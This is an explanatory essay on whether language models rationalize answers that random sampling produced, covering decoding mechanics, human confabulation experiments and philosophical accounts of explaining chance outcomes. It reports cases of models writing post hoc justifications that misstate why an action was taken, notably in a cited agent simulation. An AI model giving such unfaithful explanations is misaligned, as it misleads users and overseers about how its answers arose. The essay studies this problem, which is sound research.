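# Do language models rationalize answers that sampling produced by chance?

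## How chance enters a model's answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes the probability of each possible next word, and most systems then use those probabilities to pick one at random. The same question can therefore get different answers. The model can usually produce reasons for whichever answer it gives.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard legal questions to three leading models of the time, asking each one twenty times in identical words. The questions came from US federal appeals on which the judges had split, and the models had to choose which of two parties should win. One question was whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". All three models gave different answers to it in different runs. The models wrote that the restriction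 met this standard in the runs where they upheld it, and that it did not in the runs where they favoured the other side. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed because the models had weighed the arguments differently.

Someone who sees only one of these answers gets a verdict and a competent argument for it, with no sign that the next run might go the other way. The reasons given may report what led to the answer. It is also possible that chance settled the answer first and the model then fitted reasons to it, in which case it would have argued just as fluently for the opposite answer. To tell these cases apart, we need to know where chance enters and how much of it is still visible when the model explains its answer.

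### From text to a draw

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes how a model produces one token. The input is the token history, which includes the user's question, any hidden instructions, and whatever the model has written so far. The network turns this history into an internal state, a list of numbers for each position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The network then uses the numbers at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

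The scores can be negative and do not add up to one, so a further formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature setting. Raising T makes the draw more random. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Given the same text, weights and numerical conditions, the network computes the same probabilities every time. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a standard network does not randomly sample lines of thought internally. Chance normally enters afterwards, in the decoder, the software that picks a token from the probabilities.

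Suppose a model has to name the winner of a legal case with a single token, A or B. All other tokens have negligible probability, and A scores 0.4 above B. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. At temperature 1 the probability of A is exp(0.4) / (exp(0.4) + 1), or 1.49 / 2.49, which is 0.60. That leaves 0.40 for B. These two numbers are the model's answer distribution, and the one answer that comes out in a given run is the sampled answer. (For an answer of several tokens, one multiplies the probabilities along the way.)

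The decoder makes the draw by laying the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that A occupies the stretch up to 0.60 and B the rest. It then takes a number u between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly from the same starting point. The answer is A if u is 0.35 and B if u is 0.65, although the legal arguments, the network and the probabilities are the same in both runs.

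Finally, the decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the extended text. If the decoder draws B, every later token depends on a text that contains B.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature acts on the gap between the scores. At 0.5 the gap of 0.4 counts as 0.8, and at 2 it counts as 0.2.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Answer when u = 0.65 |
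|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | A |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | B |

In the last column, the same random number gives A at the low temperature and B at the other two, so the answer can depend on the temperature setting, which has nothing to do with the case.

Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) introduced it under the name nucleus sampling. The decoder keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Google Cloud's documentation page *adjust parameter values* gives an example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, only A and B remain, and rescaling gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as in the legal case. If the legal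 case had used a top-p of 0.5, A alone would have reached the threshold and the model could not have chosen B.

Users of the newest models often cannot change these settings or turn off random sampling. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a model card from Amazon's cloud service AWS, temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit both settings. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Google made a similar change in 2026. Its Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the settings, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach.

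Random sampling rarely changes a model's answer when one answer is much more likely than the rest, but it often does when the probabilities are close. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models' judgments about persuasion across three runs with different random seeds. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment all three times on 89.8% of items, while MiniMax-M2.5 did so on only 58.5%. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a test on everyday moral disputes, the verdicts that varied most between identical runs also flipped most readily when the researchers altered the scenario. Sometimes no answer is much more likely than the others, as when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. People are most likely to ask for reasons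 when the question is close, which is also when chance affects the answer most.

### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

The softmax formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. At that setting, software skips the draw and takes the most likely token, which in the running example is always A. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used T = 0 for their three main models, but the party named as the winner still changed between runs on 10.6% of questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5.

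They could not establish the cause because the models were proprietary, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) offers a convincing explanation based on a model with public weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts that number, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Each user's token scores thus depend very slightly on how busy the server is, which is enough to change which token scores highest when two are almost tied.

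The company's researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slows the model. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

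Some providers of serving software have begun to adopt such fixes, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), but the variation remains. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed between 5% and 10%. Google Cloud's documentation, *content generation parameters*, describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic".

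A gap of 0.4 should survive most rounding errors. The risk is greater in long answers, which have many more places where a near tie can occur, and the legal questions included a request for step-by-step analysis. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding affected models less when their probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and when their answers were short. It hardly matters to the explanation whether a random number or server traffic broke the tie, because neither is a reason to decide a legal case one way or the other.

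### What a later explanation can draw on

Suppose the draw gave B, and the user then asks why. The model has no private memory of the draw. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) explains that a chat is continuous because the application around the model stores the dialogue and sends the relevant parts back with each request. The network computes its explanation from that text, as it computed the answer, and the text now includes the token B.

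The model also uses stored internal states. Recomputing everything for each new token would be slow, so servers keep a key-value cache, which holds the numbers from earlier positions that attention uses. The cache adds no independent record, because a server that lost it could rebuild it from the same tokens, apart from rounding differences.

The random number u appears in neither place. The decoder used it, but the network never received it as an input. The network didn't receive the temperature either, unless the text mentioned it. It does receive the result. Anyone who knew both the result and the probabilities could work out that u was above 0.60, but nothing more precise.

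Some information about the probabilities remains available after sampling. The network computed the 60/40 split from its state just before the answer, and later positions can reach part of that state through attention. They cannot reach the final probabilities, which go to the decoder and are not fed back into the network. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activations carried signals of its uncertainty. A model could therefore, in principle, report that B was a close call, but whether models do so has to be tested by experiment.

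Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that when two runs first differ at the sampling draw, the difference cannot show that the model had already made different choices. The A run and the B run are the same computation up to that point. If the model later writes that it had been leaning towards B all along, it is reporting a hidden preference that neither run had.

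### Answer first or reasoning first

So far the answer has come before any reasons, so the written reasons cannot have caused it. They did not exist when the decoder sampled the answer. They could still be accurate if the network had already represented the same considerations internally, but the text alone does not show whether it had.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes a simulation in which software drew each AI agent's action separately from the model's written argument for an action. Among 92,874 decisions by honest agents with visible rationales, the text supported a different action from the one drawn 27.2% of the time. The software discarded these texts, and in 11.0% of all the decisions the model wrote a replacement to suit the action drawn. The paper calls these replacements post hoc justifications. In most of the other mismatches, the agent gave no explanation.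 An observer who saw only the action and its replacement text would have had no sign that the model had first argued for something else.

Many current models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning becomes part of the token history and can influence the answer. But the decoder also samples the reasoning token by token, so chance enters earlier. Suppose that in the legal case, 60% of runs begin with the statute's wording and 40% with its purpose. If the first opening leads to A with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.075, the overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075, which is again 0.60. Yet after either opening, the verdict is nearly certain. An explanation that cites the statute's purpose may correctly describe how a run reached B but omit that the run began with the purpose by chance.

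Reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily determine it. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* interrupted models' reasoning at successive steps and forced an answer each time. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed briefly and then reverted about three times per reasoning text. Some steps evidently come after the answer has settled, while others coincide with real changes in it.

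When a user asks for an explanation later in the conversation, the model may not have the earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude Fable 5.2, that reasoning travels in separate blocks, which the developer's software has to pass back. If the conversation moves to a model that cannot read them, such as Claude Opus 5.5, the system drops the blocks. If the user then asks why the answer was B, the new model has to construct an explanation from the rest of the conversation.

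### Faithfulness, rationalization and confabulation

A self-explanation is a model's own statement of why it gave an answer. It is faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) summarizes Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that the plausibility of an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness. The legal analyses above are a reason to take this argument seriously, since a lawyer found nothing wrong with the arguments on either side.

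Rationalization means giving reasons for an outcome that those reasons did not bring about, even if they are good reasons. If the model writes that B had the better case on the burden of proof, it may be right about the law, but it is still rationalizing if the burden of proof played no part in producing that answer. If the burden of proof did raise B's score, but not above A's, it is less clear whether the model is rationalizing. That depends on what one expects a true explanation of a chance outcome to include.

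Confabulation is a false account of one's own acts or memories, given without intent to deceive. Psychologists apply the word to people, including those who explain choices they did not make. An example from a model would be a statement that it had compared the two parties' evidence at length before choosing B, when the decoder had drawn B as the first token. Shkolnikov uses the word more broadly, for any rationale that a model generates after the choice has entered the text and that does not report a reason that caused the choice. By that definition, many rationalizations are also confabulations. Neither term implies that the model is lying, which also requires an intent to mislead.

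## How people explain choices they did not make

Psychologists study confabulation by hiding the true cause of a person's choice and asking the person to explain the choice. The same method can work on a language model, because a researcher controls the model's input and can edit the record of its answers. However, most of the human experiments involve a hidden influence or a swapped result. Only a few involve a choice made by chance, and those did not measure the reasons people give.

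### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

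Since the pairs did not differ, nobody can have picked one because its knit really was better. The true cause of any one person's choice is still uncertain, because the researchers knew that position had shifted the group's choices but not which people it had affected. Even without this effect, about a quarter of the people would have taken the pair on the right.

Another of their experiments has the same gap. They had 81 students memorize pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the target words (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide". If the pairs never put anyone off a target word, about half of the students who named one after a relevant pair would have named it anyway. Those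 students' reasons may have been good, but nobody could tell which students they were.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. If so, an outsider should be able to explain the choice just as accurately. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a candidate's long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including the candidate's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the candidate and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed the effects from short descriptions of the details.

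| Judgment of the candidate | Correlation of participants' reports with the true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were very accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for research on models, because a model that correctly names the influence on its answer may only be applying general knowledge about what influences such answers. Researchers can get a baseline by having a second model guess the influence from only a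 description of the case.

To repeat the stockings experiment on a model, a researcher would change something irrelevant that shifts the distribution of its answers, such as the order of the options, and then ask the model for its reasons. The order is in the text, so the model could in principle report it, just as the shoppers could see where the stockings lay. Unlike with shoppers, the researcher can put the same question to the same model hundreds of times and measure how much the order changes the probability of each answer. The effect on a single sampled answer would still be uncertain, because if the order raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.6, many of the runs that end in B would have ended in B anyway.

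### An action prompted in the silent hemisphere

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. After the operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most patients cannot produce speech. The patient will deny seeing anything but can still point to a matching object with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

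In the late 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this arrangement to prompt an action whose cause the speaking half of the brain did not know. Gazzaniga describes the test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). They showed a snow scene to the patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left hemisphere. The patient then chose from a set of pictures. The left hand correctly picked a shovel to match the snow, and the right hand picked a chicken to match the foot. When the researchers asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient immediately said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

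The researchers knew what had caused this individual choice because they had supplied the snow scene. They also knew that the information had not reached the part of the brain that was answering. The patient could accurately have said "I don't know" but gave an explanation instead. Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the source of such explanations the interpreter.

The patient, known as P.S., was unusual. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports that his right hemisphere could spell out answers in Scrabble letters, which no other split-brain patient could do. When asked what job he would pick, his right hemisphere spelled "automobile race", but in speech he said he would be a draftsman. He had suffered severe convulsions at about age two, and the paper warns against treating his right hemisphere as typical. The shovel test shows that a system can produce a fluent explanation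 without the relevant information, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in people with intact brains.

The Scientific American article also describes a test with real randomness. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order, and people guess where it will appear next. Someone who always guessed the top would be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, which is what they would score if they guessed the top at random on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). According to Gazzaniga, the left hemisphere always has a theory of the sequence, however outlandish.

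The shovel test is the human experiment that most resembles a model's position after sampling. The speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene, and the network never receives the decoder's random number. But the patient's other hemisphere had seen the snow, which was a sensible reason to pick a shovel, whereas the random number is not a reason to pick B and no part of the model holds a better one. To copy the test, a researcher would have an outside process choose the model's answer for a known reason, put that answer into the conversation as the model's own, and ask the model to explain it.

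### Swapped photographs

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observe that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet nobody was continuing its experiments. They intended their own method, choice blindness, to fill this gap. It lets researchers identify when an individual gives a false explanation and compare it with that person's explanations of real choices.

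*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the original experiment, in which 120 people saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a card trick to replace the chosen face with the rejected one. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps analyzed (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every later claim to have noticed was included. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

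Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. The scores did not differ between swapped and real choices. A few of the explanations after a swap mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, so they were certainly confabulated. Others evidently described the face the person had actually chosen. For example, someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph on the table. Many more could have applied to either face.

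Johansson and colleagues' comparison shows that confidence and detail do not help distinguish real reasons from invented ones, at least for quick judgments of faces. They also consider a radical reading, in which ordinary explanations are confabulated too and it is the truthful ones that need proving. The data do not establish this, since a person could report a real reason in one case and invent one in the next, in the same tone of voice.

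The researchers knew which face each person had picked, so they knew that any account of picking the other one was false. They did not know the true reasons for the original choice. The participants could have noticed the swap, since they had looked at both faces and pointed to one seconds earlier. In a version with eye-tracking, they looked at the pictures both before and after the swap. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said afterwards that they would have noticed such a trick.

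Swapping people's choices can also change what they remember and like. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the substituted picture as their own choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which people came to like the substituted option better within seconds. Researchers have extended the method to many other decisions, including investments and pensions in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making* and, in 2026, the preferences of human annotators who compare models' answers.

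If a researcher copies this design on a model by replacing A with B in the conversation, the model has no separate memory of A to compare with the record. The only clues to the swap are that B may be an unlikely answer for the model to have written or may not fit the surrounding text. It would be closer to the photograph experiment to leave the original answer in place and misreport it in a later message. The model could then check the claim against the original answer, as the participants could have checked the face against their memory.

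### Reversed opinions

People might be more likely to notice a switch in their moral views than in a choice between two strangers' faces, which matters little to most of them. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 160 people in a park rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered statements with the opposite meaning. When people turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and left their ratings next to the opposite statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read e-mail now appeared to agree that it should be allowed to.

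The researchers then had each person read out and explain three ratings, two of them reversed. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the question, and 69% accepted at least one. Independent raters who read the transcripts found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but they missed about a third of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than the rest.

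The unnoticed reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, which suggests that these people did have real opinions. Hall and colleagues point out that any test that ruled out such opinions would also rule out most of what surveys measure. People may instead see merit on both sides of a hard question and argue for whichever side they believe they have taken. Their arguments may then be sincere, and even good, without explaining the original rating. Much the same could be true of the legal analyses that models wrote for opposite verdicts.

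In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether altering people's answers changes their later opinions. They reversed some of the political opinions that 140 people had just given, then asked one group only to confirm the altered answers and the other to argue for them as well. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the group that had argued for them had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

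So an explanation can misdescribe what a person originally thought and still become an accurate description of what they think now. In both studies, the participants had stated their original opinion minutes before, and the researchers knew what it was but not where it came from. A version for models would compare two conversations. In one, the model would only accept a false report of its answer, and in the other it would also defend the reported answer. The researchers would then ask the original question again in both. Any effect would last only while the earlier exchange stayed in the model's context.

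### Choices that chance settled

In the studies so far, people either had a preference or responded to an influence that the researchers had arranged. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) set up a choice that preference could not guide. Participants rated holiday destinations and then took what they believed was a test of subliminal perception. For each choice, the screen flashed meaningless strings of symbols, which participants took to be the names of two destinations shown too quickly to read. They learned which destination they had supposedly picked only after choosing.

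Participants could not have based these choices on anything about the destinations, yet they rated the chosen ones higher afterwards than before. Their ratings did not shift this way when a computer chose for them. Believing that one has chosen something seems to be enough to make it more attractive, even if the choice was arbitrary.

Researchers made the choice blind to address a statistical objection. Since the 1950s, psychologists had asked people to rate some items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and rate everything again. People usually rated the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower, and psychologists generally concluded that choosing had changed what people liked. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern appears even when nobody's preferences change.

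Suppose a woman rates two posters at 5, but her ratings are imprecise and she really likes one at 5.5 and the other at 4.5. If she chooses the one she likes more with probability 0.8, and her second ratings reflect her real liking, the expected gap between the chosen and the rejected poster is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, up from zero in her first ratings. This gap comes from a preference that the first ratings missed, but it looks as if choosing changed how much she liked the posters. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate the items twice before they chose. The ratings still spread apart in the direction of the later choice.

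A blind choice avoids the problem because it carries no information about what the person likes. In the example, the probability of choosing the better-liked poster falls to 0.5, and the expected gap is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Any spread that remains must come from the choice or from what people believe about it. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled studies that had controlled for this problem in various ways, and still found an effect. The effect is real, though the older studies probably exaggerated it.

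The objection applies equally to models. If a model names B and afterwards gives B a better score, B may already have been the more likely answer. To find an effect of the draw itself, a researcher has to compare runs that started from the same probabilities and differ only in what the decoder drew, or assign the answer at random. The researcher should also describe some assignments to the model as its own choice and others as a computer's, because the effect in people depended on this. Sharot and her colleagues measured ratings rather than reasons, so their experiment makes it likely, but didn't test, that people would have defended their blind choices of holiday.

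In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom (2016) found that people can also be wrong about when they chose. Five white circles appeared on a screen, and participants had to pick one silently before one of them turned red. They then reported whether they had picked the red circle, had picked a different one, or had not had time to pick. The computer selected the red circle at random, so people who had really chosen beforehand should have matched it 20% of the time. Participants claimed a match on roughly 30% of trials when the circle turned red after a very short delay, and the figure fell towards 20% with longer delays.

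If people unknowingly adopted the red circle as their choice in a share s of the trials, they would claim a match in 0.2 + 0.8s of all trials. Setting this equal to the observed 0.3 makes s about one in eight. Bear and Bloom suggest that the red circle influenced a choice still in progress, which people then experienced as having come first. A general tendency to claim success would not explain why the effect fades as the delay grows, though people may also be readier to claim a match when they are unsure what they picked. Only the participant could know the silent choice, so the researchers could detect the error only in the average. With a model, the order of events is on record, so a researcher can check the output for a claim that the model had settled on B before the decoder drew it.

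### Did people really not know?

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argue that psychologists have been too quick to declare people unaware of what influences them. They say a test of awareness should be reliable, cover the information that actually drove the behaviour, take place as close as possible to the decision, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows. Many famous experiments fail at least one of these criteria.

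In the stocking study, for example, Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people carried over a shopper's habit of holding off on the first items they saw. Someone who works from left to right and keeps the latest pair unless it seems worse will often choose the pair on the right. If they tell the interviewer they chose it because it seemed the best, they are honestly reporting their immediate reason. Position mattered only because it determined which pair came last. On this account, the shoppers were right about how they judged but didn't know why the procedure favoured one side. They were still wrong if they thought the fabric was better.

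*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, rather than whether they can observe themselves deciding. That seems right, but the distinction helps little when someone wants to know why a choice came out as it did, because that is a question about causes. Other psychologists also questioned the statistics. They reanalysed the job-candidate experiment soon after it appeared and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

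Another objection to choice blindness is that people noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. In those interviews, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped photographs. But Johansson and colleagues accept that they would probably have found more detections by asking directly at the moment of the swap, and that most people would have spotted the swaps if the task had been to look for them. They relied on spontaneous remarks because people seldom expect a trick in everyday life. Their results therefore apply to unsuspecting people. Similarly, a model that accepts a swapped answer in ordinary conversation might reject it when someone asks whether the answer is really its own.

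Some evidence suggests that people can register a swap even when they do not object to it. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Each person in the main group reviewed four of their own answers, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. They rated their confidence in each answer, then said whether they wanted to change it. They kept 55% of the altered answers. Their average confidence in these was 74.2 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for unaltered answers of similar strength.

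Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. The term may be too strong, because a person who reads a view they do not hold could feel less sure of it without registering, consciously or otherwise, that anyone had altered the answer. Some may also have had doubts and not bothered to act on them. Either way, the confidence scale picked up something that the yes-or-no measure missed. Experiments on models should therefore record how confident a model is in the answer attributed to it, as well as whether it disputes that answer. The Argentine results also show a limit to the effect of such tricks. In a face-to-face version with 56 people, the altered answers suggested that participants were aligned with the rival candidate, but none changed their voting intention.

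More recent work suggests that people know a good deal about some of their decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, had people make many choices between options that differed in several attributes. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute, and compared these weights with the ones people reported. The reports were fairly accurate on average. Nisbett and Wilson would also expect accuracy here, since the attributes are in plain view and are plausible reasons for a choice. These choices are also more like most decisions people care about than a choice among identical stockings is.

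People can know how much different factors matter to them across many choices without knowing why one close choice went the way it did. Someone may correctly say that price matters to them twice as much as location, and still have no idea why they took the first of two nearly equal flats when they might have taken the second on another day. Similarly, a model could have accurate information about what moves its answer distribution and still wrongly present one sampled answer as the only one its reasons allowed.

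### When a false explanation counts as confabulation

In *Brain Fiction* (2005), the philosopher William Hirstein says that people confabulate when they confidently claim and believe something on poor grounds, and don't know the grounds are poor but should. A confabulation can therefore be true by luck. Hirstein's main examples are neurological patients whose brains produce a false memory or perception and then fail to check it. The split-brain patient fits this definition well, because he had no information about why his left hand had moved but answered without hesitation.

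It is harder to say whether the shoppers should have known better, since nobody had warned them about position and most people would have made the same mistake. This condition is just as hard to apply to a model. A model has no access to the random number used in sampling, but its training data may include a great deal about how language models sample their answers, so it could mention that chance might have determined its answer. Hirstein's definition also requires deciding whether the model believes anything, a question that most experiments on explanations can leave open.

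Lisa Bortolotti argues in *Stranger than Fiction* (2018) that people can benefit from confabulating about everyday choices. When they confabulate, they don't know some of the factors that led to their choice, and they give a poorly grounded explanation. This makes their view of themselves less accurate and may lead to further false beliefs, such as that one pair of stockings was better made. But it also helps them see themselves as competent agents who act for reasons. Saying "I don't know, I just picked one" would be more accurate but would end the conversation, while stating a reason lets other people examine and challenge it.

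The last of these benefits could also apply to models, since a lawyer can check a model's argument for B against the statute and the precedents, regardless of whether that argument helped produce the answer.

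## What a true explanation of a chance outcome would say

A user who asks a model why it answered B may want an argument for B or an account of how the model produced that answer. If the decoder sampled B with probability 0.40, a good argument for B meets only the first request. Philosophers of science have long debated what, if anything, explains a chance event. Their usual examples are atoms and coins, but most of the debate also applies to a sampled answer.

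### Explaining an improbable event

Carl Hempel, who developed the leading account of scientific explanation of his time, thought that a probabilistic explanation must show that the event was highly likely. An answer of B sampled with probability 0.40 would then have no explanation. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, argued against this with the example of a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so a given one is very unlikely to decay in any short interval. Some do, and physics explains how. A complete explanation gives the theory of how a particle can escape from the nucleus, derives from it the probability that this nucleus would decay in the interval, and adds, in what Railton calls a parenthetic addendum, that the nucleus did decay.

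A chance outcome can be explained whatever its probability. If a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black stop, and we can explain why it stopped on red, then we can explain a stop on black in the same way, changing only the addendum, because the same process produces both. Railton quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's remark that the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome.

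For the legal case, an explanation of this form would be that the network computed probabilities of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B from the text of the question, the decoder drew at random, and the draw gave B. In a run that gave A, only the last clause would differ. So if a model's explanations after A and after B have nothing in common, at least one of them is not of this form.

Railton meant his account only for real chance, and a decoder's random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm. Strictly speaking, the answer was B because the random number u was 0.65 and A's stretch of the line ended at 0.60. Railton would presumably prefer that explanation, since he denies that chance can explain what did not happen by chance. But that explanation contains nothing about the case. For anyone interested in the model's reasons, it makes no difference whether the number came from an algorithm or a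 decaying atom.

### Why B rather than A

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. He distinguishes asking why something happened from asking the contrastive question of why it happened rather than something else. For example, Lewis's liking for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains helps to explain why he visited Melbourne in 1979. It doesn't explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would equally have helped cause a trip to Oxford. The invitation from Monash University does explain that, since it would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford.

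A chance event has a causal history, so we can explain why it happened. But if the process had produced outcome A instead of B, A would have had the same causal history. Lewis concludes that nobody can explain why a chance process produced one outcome rather than the other, whatever their probabilities.

*Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (Hitchcock, 1999) argues that if we can explain undetermined events at all, we can also explain why they happened rather than their alternatives. By this criterion, a factor is relevant to why B came out rather than A if it changes the probability of B, given that the outcome was A or B. Suppose the statute's purpose supports B, and without it the probability of B would have been 0.20 rather than 0.40. The purpose is then relevant to why the model answered B rather than A.

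Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, thinks this standard is too weak. On his account, the cited factors must have caused the outcome and also make it more probable than its rival, so a coin's bias towards tails does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. He imagines 1,000 draws from an urn that holds four red balls for every green one, which yield 795 red balls and 205 green. The urn's contents explain why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why any green ball was green rather than red.

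| Account | When the answer is A: can the case explain why A rather than B? | When the answer is B: can the case explain why B rather than A? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | No | No |
| Sober | Yes, if what the model took from the case made A likelier than B | No |
| Hitchcock | Yes, by citing what changed the odds | Yes, by citing what changed the odds |

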